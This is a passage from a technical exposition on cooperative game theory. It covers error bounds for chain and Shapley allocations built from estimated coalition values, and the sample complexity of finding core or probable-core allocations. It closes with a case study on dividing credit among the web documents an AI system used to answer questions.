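δ √(t(n − t)/(n − 1)) × 1/√(k(n − k)).

It remains to add this up for k from 1 to n − 1. The sum of the last factor is less than π, because it is less than the integral of 1/√(x(n − x)) from 0 to n. And t(n − t) is at most n²/4. So no deficit exceeds

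(π/2) × n/√(n − 1) × δ.

This grows with the square root of n, while the bound for a single order grows with n.

| Players | One order, (n − 1)δ | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9δ | 5.2δ |
| 20 | 19δ | 7.2δ |
| 100 | 99δ | 15.8δ |

The true worst case is smaller still. For ten players, adding up the weights directly shows that it is about 3.1δ, which an additive game with unfavourable errors reaches. With four players or fewer, (n − 1)δ is the smaller of the two bounds. It holds for every order, so it also holds for the average.

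Averaging marginal contributions over every order requires an estimate for every coalition, so large groups require averaging over a random sample of orders instead, a method that *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) credits to Castro and colleagues. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to determine how many orders are enough. Here, every marginal contribution lies between 0 and 1, so about 1,200 random orders are enough to put all ten players' payments within 0.05 of the Shapley value with 95 per cent confidence.

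If the coalition values are exact, this sampling error cannot cause a deficit, because each sampled order gives a core allocation and so does the average of any number of them. Kera and colleagues also use an estimator that samples coalitions instead of orders. Its payments are correct on average and always add up to v(N), but they can fall outside the core even in an additive game, where any single order gives the exact payments.

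With estimated values, a limited sample of orders may by bad luck include too many in which the errors harm the same coalition. If the errors do not depend on which orders the players draw, Hoeffding's inequality shows that K orders add at most

(n − 1)δ √(2 ln((2ⁿ − 2)/ρ)/K)

to the bound, with probability at least 1 − ρ. For twenty players and 95 per cent confidence, about 1,350 orders add 3δ. The total of 10.2δ is still well below the 19δ for a single order, and it takes fewer than 26,000 estimates instead of more than a million.

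Averaging over orders mainly protects against errors that persist when the players repeat an observation, such as a bias in how they assess certain coalitions. It does little against random noise that is independent across observations. If ten players draw K orders and observe each prefix once per order, the expected worst deficit is at most 3.35/√K. Observing a single chain K times gives 3.33/√K with the same number of observations.

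### Reaching the core exactly

Players may accept a small deficit, but they sometimes want an allocation that is in the core with high probability. For some games, no number of observations is enough to find one.

Suppose two players make 1 together, player 1 makes p alone, and player 2 makes 1 − p alone. The only core allocation is (p, 1 − p). If each observation of player 1 is a success or a failure, finding p is like finding the exact bias of a coin, which no finite number of tosses can determine.

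The general result of Tran and colleagues, mentioned earlier, applies to every core with fewer than n − 1 dimensions, the dimension of the set of all allocations. For any finite sample, an algorithm that succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time in one of the two games they construct fails more than 30 per cent of the time in the other. They add that the same problem arises when the core has all n − 1 dimensions but can be arbitrarily thin. The number of observations needed must therefore depend on some measure of the core's thickness, such as the margin ς.

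When the margin is positive, the core has all n − 1 dimensions. Tran and colleagues present an algorithm for this case, assuming that the game is supermodular and that the players know v(N).

1. Choose n orders.
2. In each round, observe every prefix of every order once, which takes at most n² observations.
3. Average the results so far to estimate the n chain allocations, and use Hoeffding's inequality to draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the true vertex.
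4. Stop when the regions are small compared with the distances between them, and return the average of the n estimates.

With three players, the three true vertices form a triangle inside the core. The players don't know its exact corners, but if the regions around them are small enough, the centre of the estimated triangle lies inside every triangle with one corner in each region, including the true one. Two vertices are not enough, because the line between them moves when either one does. In general, with fewer than n vertices, no point is certain to be in the core.

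The stopping rule makes "small enough" precise. For each estimated vertex, it considers the flat surface through the other n − 1, moved slightly towards that vertex to allow for their errors. The vertex's region must be more than 2n times as far from this surface as the largest of the other regions is wide. The factor n appears because the average of n vertices is only 1/n as far from each face as the opposite vertex is. (The paper's pseudocode tests for n times the width, which is half of what its theorem requires.)

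The number of rounds depends on the choice of orders. Tran and colleagues first take one order and the n − 1 orders that result from swapping two neighbours in it. For these they prove that a number of observations of the order of

n¹⁵/ς⁴

is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. The vertices lie close together, so the regions around them have to become very small. In the running example, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 2 have the average (13.3, 40, 46.7), which gives player 1 only 3.3 more than they make alone.

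The second choice is to rotate one order, so that every player takes every place once. In the running example, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 average to (30, 40, 30), the allocation deepest inside the core. The bound improves to the order of

n⁵c⁴/ς⁴,

but only under an assumption. The *width* of the shape that the n vertices span, a measure of how far it is from being flat, must be at least nς/c for some constant c. Tran and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for one especially regular core. For other games they rely on simulations of 20,000 random games at each of eight sizes from 10 to 1,000 players, in which c stayed below about 30. That is reassuring about growth with n, but c enters the bound to the fourth power, and 30⁴ is 810,000.

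Both bounds also grow faster with n than they appear to. When the total is 1, the margin ς cannot exceed 2/(n(n − 1)), so 1/ς⁴ grows at least as fast as n⁸. For the ten-player game with a margin of 1/45, n⁵/ς⁴ is about 4 × 10¹¹ before multiplying by the constants.

The tests of the algorithm used random games with two to ten players. In one set, a player who joins a coalition of size s adds s + 1 plus a random number between 0 and 0.9, and all the values are then scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper gives the margin of these games as about 0.1/n, but the scaling divides by a total that grows like n²/2, which would make the margin closer to 0.2/n². The number of observations grew at nearly the rate of the second bound. In another set, the random number could be as large as 1, so the margin could be arbitrarily close to zero, and the number of observations still grew more slowly than exponentially.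 Ten players are too few to show much about larger groups.

*Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier method that does not require supermodularity. The method looks for an allocation that is stable under every distribution close to the observed data, which include a result for every coalition in each round. Tran and colleagues point out that if the players can observe only one coalition at a time, this method needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ observations.

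### A shorter route from a single order

Tran and colleagues leave open how many observations are necessary, and no later paper appears to have improved their bounds. But a simpler rule for the same problem, which uses one order and its neighbours, needs far fewer observations. This is also a new calculation.

For players i and i + 1 in the order, let

cᵢ = v(Sᵢ₊₁) − v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁∪{i+1}) + v(Sᵢ₋₁).

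This is how much player i's presence raises the next player's contribution. It is the left side of a local inequality, so it is at least ς.

The chain rule still gives a core allocation if the players overstate the value of each prefix Sᵢ by any amount between 0 and cᵢ. Overstating it hurts a coalition T only if T contains player i + 1 but not player i. The members of T who come before player i + 1 then all belong to Sᵢ₋₁. With exact values, player i + 1 receives their contribution to Sᵢ, which is at least cᵢ more than their contribution to those earlier members alone. At each such point in the order, T therefore has a surplus of at least cᵢ, which covers its loss there.

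In the running example, c₁ is 10 and c₂ is 40. The players may treat {1} as worth anything from 10 to 20 and {1,2} as worth anything from 40 to 80. The upper end of each range gives the allocation (20, 60, 20), which is in the core.

The players can use this without knowing ς. They repeatedly sample the values of the n − 1 prefixes and the n − 1 coalitions Sᵢ₋₁∪{i+1} until all the averages are very probably within δ of the true values. Each estimate of cᵢ combines at most four of these averages, so it is off by at most 4δ. Once every estimate is at least 6δ, every true cᵢ is at least 2δ. The players then compute the chain allocation from the averages and transfer δ from the last player to the first. Each of these prefixes then receives between 0 and 2δ more than its true value, so the resulting allocation is in the core.

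They can stop at the latest when δ has fallen to ς/10. For a single check at that point, Hoeffding's inequality gives a total of

2(n − 1) × 50 ln(4(n − 1)/ρ)/ς²

observations, which is of the order of n log n/ς². Checking repeatedly along the way requires dividing ρ among the checks, which adds little. For the ten-player game with a margin of 1/45, the total is about 12 million. If the players know the margin beforehand, they can skip the extra coalitions and set δ = ς/2, and the 214,500 observations from the start of this section are enough.

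The rule returns an allocation near a vertex of the core, so some coalitions may have almost no surplus. Averaging widely spread vertices gives an allocation deeper inside the core. This requires some extra observations, which may be worthwhile if the coalition values could change later.

### The probable core

In games that are not supermodular, the players have no short list of coalitions from which to compute the payments. One response is to give up protecting every coalition. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, use a relaxation that tolerates a few violations. Let D be a probability distribution over coalitions, and let ε* be the least-core deficit of the game. An allocation u is in the *θ-probable least core* if a coalition S drawn from D satisfies

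u(S) + ε* ≥ v(S)

with probability at least 1 − θ. If the core is non-empty, ε* is 0, and the set is simply a probable core.

To find one, the players solve the linear program for coalitions drawn from D, as in the last method of the previous section. Yan and Procaccia prove that a number of draws of the order of

(n + ln(1/ρ))/θ²

is enough, with probability at least 1 − ρ. The players never need to know ε*. Leaving out coalitions can only make the program easier to satisfy, so the deficit it finds is at most ε*. Benmerzoug and Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, point out that the program must rule out a negative ε explicitly, since the sample may not contain N.

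Ignoring constants and logarithms, Harris and colleagues' alternative, which takes n²/θ draws, is better when θ is below 1/n. For twenty players and θ = 0.01, it takes on the order of 40,000 draws, compared with 200,000 for the other method. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, prove another bound for the probable core using the *VC dimension*, which measures how many ways a family of rules can sort objects into two classes. Here each allocation is a rule that sorts coalitions into those that get enough and those that do not.

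Even a small θ can leave many coalitions unprotected, including important ones. Under the uniform distribution, most coalitions of twenty players have about ten members, and those with one to four members make up only 0.6 per cent of the total. An allocation could therefore leave every coalition of up to four players worse off than on its own and still be in the 0.01-probable core.

The definition also does not limit the size of the violations. In a unanimity game where ten of the twenty players are indispensable, suppose one of the other ten gets the whole value of 1. The only coalitions with a deficit are the 512, about one in 2,000, that contain all ten indispensable players but not the player who gets the 1. Each is short by 1. Because the game is supermodular, the chain rule would have left none of them with a deficit, using 19 values.

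Because the players choose D, they can give more weight to the coalitions most likely to leave. For instance, they could draw the coalition's size first, so that small coalitions appear as often as large ones. The guarantee then applies to that distribution. But a guarantee for every coalition would require θ to be below the probability of the least likely coalition, which means more than 2ⁿ draws if D is uniform.

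For very large groups, Yan and Procaccia also allow an additional deficit of ε in each inequality. The number of draws then grows only with the logarithm of n, although it also depends on the ratio of the largest coalition value to the smallest. By contrast, any deterministic method that approximates most coalitions' deficits under the nucleolus, for all games and distributions, needs at least on the order of 2^(n/3) sampled values.

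Yan and Procaccia tested sampling on three games with 10 to 14 players, where they could compute the exact least core for comparison. The players were the variables in a dataset, and a coalition's value was the accuracy of a statistical classifier that used only those variables. Sampling a small fraction of the coalitions was enough to find allocations that satisfied nearly all the inequalities. Yan and Procaccia choose the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squares. This is not always the Shapley value in supermodular games, although they say it is. In the running example, equal shares of 33.3 have the smallest possible sum of squares and are in the core, but the Shapley value is (30, 40, 30).

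*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that avoid the linear program. One of them fixes ε and starts from equal shares. Whenever a sampled coalition has a deficit above ε, the method raises the members' payments equally, then adjusts everyone's payments to restore the total. If the ε-core is non-empty, the expected violations shrink as T^(−1/4) after T steps, so halving them takes sixteen times as many steps.

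All these guarantees hold when the value of each sampled coalition is exact and only the choice of coalitions is random. *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (2023) treats the values themselves as random. It seeks an allocation that no coalition will want to leave once the random values are realised, and it allows each player to have a private sample of past outcomes. This is more demanding than stability on average. If a pair makes 0 or 1 with equal probability, a combined payment of 0.5 is enough on average, but half the time the pair makes 1 and would have done better on its own.

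## A test case: sharing credit among the sources an AI system used

When an AI system answers a question from web pages, it draws on several creators' work but may send few readers to any of them, so platforms are looking for other ways to pay creators. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace that Microsoft announced in February 2026 to pay publishers for the value their content delivers. The announcement did not specify how to divide the money. The two propositions on chain allocations from estimated values come from a paper about this problem.

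Harris and colleagues treat credit sharing as a cooperative game. The players are the creators of the documents that the system used, with one document each in the experiments. They scale the reward that the answer earned so that v(N) = 1. For a smaller set of documents S, v(S) is the reward an answer would have earned if the system had seen only those documents. Nobody observes that reward, so the platform needs an estimate v̂(S). It can get one by having a language model answer from S alone and then having a model judge the result.

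The same description fits a generated video that shows several people's likenesses, where the reward might be advertising revenue. Observing v(S) would then require making and releasing another video. Harris and colleagues ran experiments only on documents.

### The experiments

Each test instance was a question with 10 or 32 documents, and there were 32 instances per dataset. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the question from a given set S of documents, with instructions to use no other information, and a second call graded the answer, so each coalition required two calls. The estimate v̂(S) was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

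One dataset was BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several web pages. It labels documents as *gold* (enough to answer the question alone), *evidence* (enough only in combination) or *negative* (no help). The labels were unreliable. Only 64 per cent of gold documents led to a correct answer on their own, and some reappeared word for word among the evidence documents. Harris and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Pro write a synthetic set of questions. Each could be answered either from one gold document or from 2 to 10 evidence documents together, and every gold document in this set was enough by itself.

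The baseline was Yan and Procaccia's sampling method with 4,096 random coalitions, which took 8,192 calls. Harris and colleagues proposed *constraint generation* instead. It starts with a few coalitions, solves the least-core program for them, looks for a coalition whose deficit is larger than the solution allows, adds it and solves again. It stops when the search finds no such coalition. The search can draw coalitions at random, 64 at a time, or use a language model to identify coalitions that may be getting too little credit.

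They scored each allocation by the 99th percentile of its deficits on 4,096 other random coalitions. The maximum would have been too sensitive, because a single correct answer from the model's memory can produce a deficit of 1.

With 32 documents from BrowseComp-Plus, constraint generation with random coalitions matched the baseline's deficit of about 0.64 using a median of about 2,200 calls. On the synthetic questions, its deficit was 0.47, compared with 0.48 for the baseline, with similar savings. When a language model proposed the coalitions, the median fell to between 64 and 145 calls, but average deficits ranged from 0.51 to 0.80. Harris and colleagues describe savings of "orders of magnitude" in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, but at equal deficits on BrowseComp-Plus, the saving is closer to a factor of four.

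With 10 documents there are only 1,024 coalitions, so the baseline is almost exact. In one synthetic instance, constraint generation reached the best deficit of 0.5 in 30 to 60 calls, while the baseline needed about 1,000. A language model that proposed an allocation in a single call left a deficit of about 0.82. Across the 10-document instances, the version of constraint generation that used a language model to choose the starting coalitions and to find those credited with less than their value came within 0.01 of the best deficit more than 90 per cent of the time, with fewer than 100 calls.

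Methods with similar deficits can distribute credit very differently. The baseline gave some credit to 72 per cent of the negative documents, because random coalitions often contain them alongside useful ones. The versions in which a language model searched for coalitions that received less credit than their value gave credit to at most 2 per cent of the negative documents, but some of these versions gave none to up to 47 per cent of the gold documents.

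These experiments test algorithms for the least core, and none computes a chain allocation. For 32 documents, the chain rule would need only 31 estimates, or 62 calls. Whether a method with so few calls would be safe depends on whether the game is supermodular.

### Questions with two sufficient sets

Rewards here are either 0 or 1. If adding documents never lowers the reward, the game is supermodular only if it is a unanimity game, meaning there is a single minimal set of documents that is sufficient for a reward of 1.

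The synthetic questions do not meet this condition. The gold document g is sufficient on its own, and so is the set E of evidence documents, which does not contain g. As Harris and colleagues point out, a game with 0/1 rewards has a non-empty core only if some document belongs to every sufficient set. No document belongs to both {g} and E, so the core is empty.

As with groups A and B in Example 3.3, two disjoint sets can each produce the whole reward, so the largest deficit is at least 1/2. Giving 1/2 to g and a total of 1/2 to E achieves this lower bound, because every sufficient coalition contains either g or all of E.

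The chain rule does much worse. It gives the whole reward to the creator whose document first makes the answer correct. If g joins before E is complete, g gets everything and E has a deficit of 1. Otherwise, the last evidence document gets everything and g has a deficit of 1. One of these deficits occurs in every order, even when all the estimates are exact and the chain errors are therefore 0. Proposition B.1 does not rule this out because it assumes that v is supermodular.

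Here are the payments for a question with four evidence documents.

| Rule | Gold document | Evidence documents | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, gold document first | 1 | 0 each | 1 |
| Chain rule, gold document last | 0 | 1 to the last, 0 to the others | 1 |
| Shapley value | 4/5 | 1/20 each | 4/5 |
| Egalitarian least core | 1/2 | 1/8 each | 1/2 |

Under the Shapley value, g loses the reward only when all four evidence documents come before it, which happens in one order in five. With ten evidence documents, g would get 10/11, and the evidence creators would together be short by 10/11.

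The least core is also easy to compute if the platform knows the *minimal winning coalitions*, the sufficient sets that contain no smaller sufficient set. Harris and colleagues prove that the program needs inequalities only for these coalitions, and this question has two, {g} and E. Finding them is the difficult part. If the search always returns the coalition with the largest deficit, it needs at most one round for each missing set and one more to confirm that none remains.

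Estimation error causes a further problem when rewards are 0 or 1, even if there is only one minimal sufficient set. Each estimate is either correct or off by 1, so a single mistake on any coalition raises both δ and the limit in Proposition B.2 to 1. If no payment is negative, no deficit can exceed 1 anyway, so the proposition is useful only when every estimate is correct, in which case it guarantees a core allocation.

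### Comparing the limit with the reported deficits

The limit of 1/2 equals the best deficit in the synthetic 10-document instance, and several other instances also end at 0.50. Some deficits are higher, which is possible when a question has more than two separate sufficient sets. If there are k sufficient sets, no two of which share a document, at least one must get 1/k or less of the credit, so the largest deficit is at least 1 − 1/k. This bound is 0.67 for three sets, 0.75 for four and 0.80 for five. The baseline ended at each of these figures in some 10-document instances from BrowseComp-Plus, where repeated gold documents could create extra sufficient sets.

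The match is suggestive but does not establish the cause in any particular instance. Harris and colleagues do not list the sufficient sets for each question, and one instance ended at 0.69, which fits no whole number k. A model that answers from memory can also make an irrelevant document look sufficient.

The average of 0.47 for 32 synthetic documents is slightly below 1/2, which the scoring rule allows. If a question has six evidence documents, a random coalition contains all six but not g with probability 1/128, about 0.8 per cent, so the 99th percentile can miss these coalitions. An allocation that gave everything to g would then score a deficit of 0, although the evidence creators were short by the full reward.

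### Rewards for partial answers

Supermodularity is more plausible when an incomplete answer earns something and the documents contribute different facts. Mobius and colleagues split news articles into separate facts and comments and identify which ones an answer uses. A set of publishers that can supply a share x of those facts and comments has value x^α, where α is at least 1. A larger α means users care more about having a complete answer.

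If each fact has only one source, x is additive, and since the value is a convex function of x, the game is supermodular. Suppose α is 2 and three documents supply 5, 3 and 2 of the ten facts in an answer. If they join in that order, the chain rule gives their creators 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. The margin is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12, so if the prefix estimates are accurate to within 0.06, no coalition has a deficit above 0.06. Transferring 0.06 from the last creator to the first removes any deficit.

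Duplicated facts work against this. Suppose two documents each have some facts of their own, making up shares a and b of the answer, and have a further share c in common. A coalition S already covers a share s that overlaps with none of these. When α is 2, the local form of supermodularity becomes

2ab ≥ c² + 2cs.

The left side measures how much the documents complement each other, and the right side how much they duplicate each other. If two documents together make up the whole answer and each has the same number of unique facts, they can share up to about 41 per cent of the facts and still meet the condition. But a document that only repeats part of another has a = 0, so it always violates the condition. Duplication also makes the condition harder to meet when the coalition already covers more of the answer.

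How common duplicates are depends on which publishers count as players. Mobius and colleagues studied answers to 1,974 searches about a heavily covered conflict between Iran and the United States. Among the articles retrieved for each search, 86.2 per cent of the cited facts and comments had a single publisher, compared with only 27.2 per cent across the full collection of articles. The average answer cited about 10.7 items, so even at the 86.2 per cent rate, only about one answer in five would have no duplicates if duplicates occurred independently. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, also notes that the content needed for an answer may appear in several retrieved documents.

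Their study also includes a form of the chain rule. If each publisher supplies one article and α is 1, paying the first publisher of each fact gives the chain allocation for the order of publication. This rewards original reporting, but 34.6 per cent of the publishers who had carried a cited item received nothing. Many of them had a positive deficit because they could have supplied facts on their own. If only a complete answer has value, the chain allocation for the same order gives everything to the publisher who supplies the last missing fact. Mobius and colleagues observe that this rewards the slowest of the essential publishers.

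Another approach to the same problem assumes diminishing returns. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) divides an answer into key points and values a set of sources by how well its best source supports each point. A second source adds only its improvement on the first. Suppose two sources support a single point with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Together they are worth 0.8, but their separate values add up to 1.4, so the core is empty. If the stronger source joins first, the chain rule gives it 0.8 and the other source nothing, which is 0.6 less than the other is worth alone. The Shapley value gives them 0.5 and 0.3, so each receives 0.3 less than it is worth alone, the smallest possible maximum shortfall. This reward function also makes the Shapley value quick to compute exactly, since the sources need only be sorted by score for each point.

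Whether the chain rule is suitable thus depends largely on the reward function. Patel and colleagues say that sources both complement and overlap each other, so a platform that wanted to use the chain rule would have to show that complementarity outweighs overlap for the documents it pays for.

### Limitations and later work

Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that they used only one leading language model as judge. Their methods still need many calls, and they could not compute exact solutions for 32 documents. They also had trouble finding questions in which documents truly depend on one another, because a model can often infer the answer from part of the evidence or from its training. Fewer documents are then indispensable, which is a problem for supermodularity with 0/1 rewards. They suggest that the reward could instead measure what the documents add to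 the model's existing knowledge.

In later work on the least core, Kera and colleagues point out that the method used by Harris and colleagues cannot penalise a player who makes the result worse, because it allows only non-negative payments. In artificial games with both useful and harmful players, Kera and colleagues measured how well the egalitarian least core identified each kind, on a scale from 0 to 1. With all coalitions, it scored 1 for both. With a random 10 per cent of coalitions, it scored 0.98 for useful players but 0.88 for harmful ones. They did not test constraint generation.

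Nagarajan and colleagues apply the least core to image classifiers, treating parts of an image as players, and think the resulting game is unlikely to be supermodular. In their experiments, misleading cues such as a coloured marker contributed less on average as more of the genuine image became visible, which could not happen in a supermodular game.
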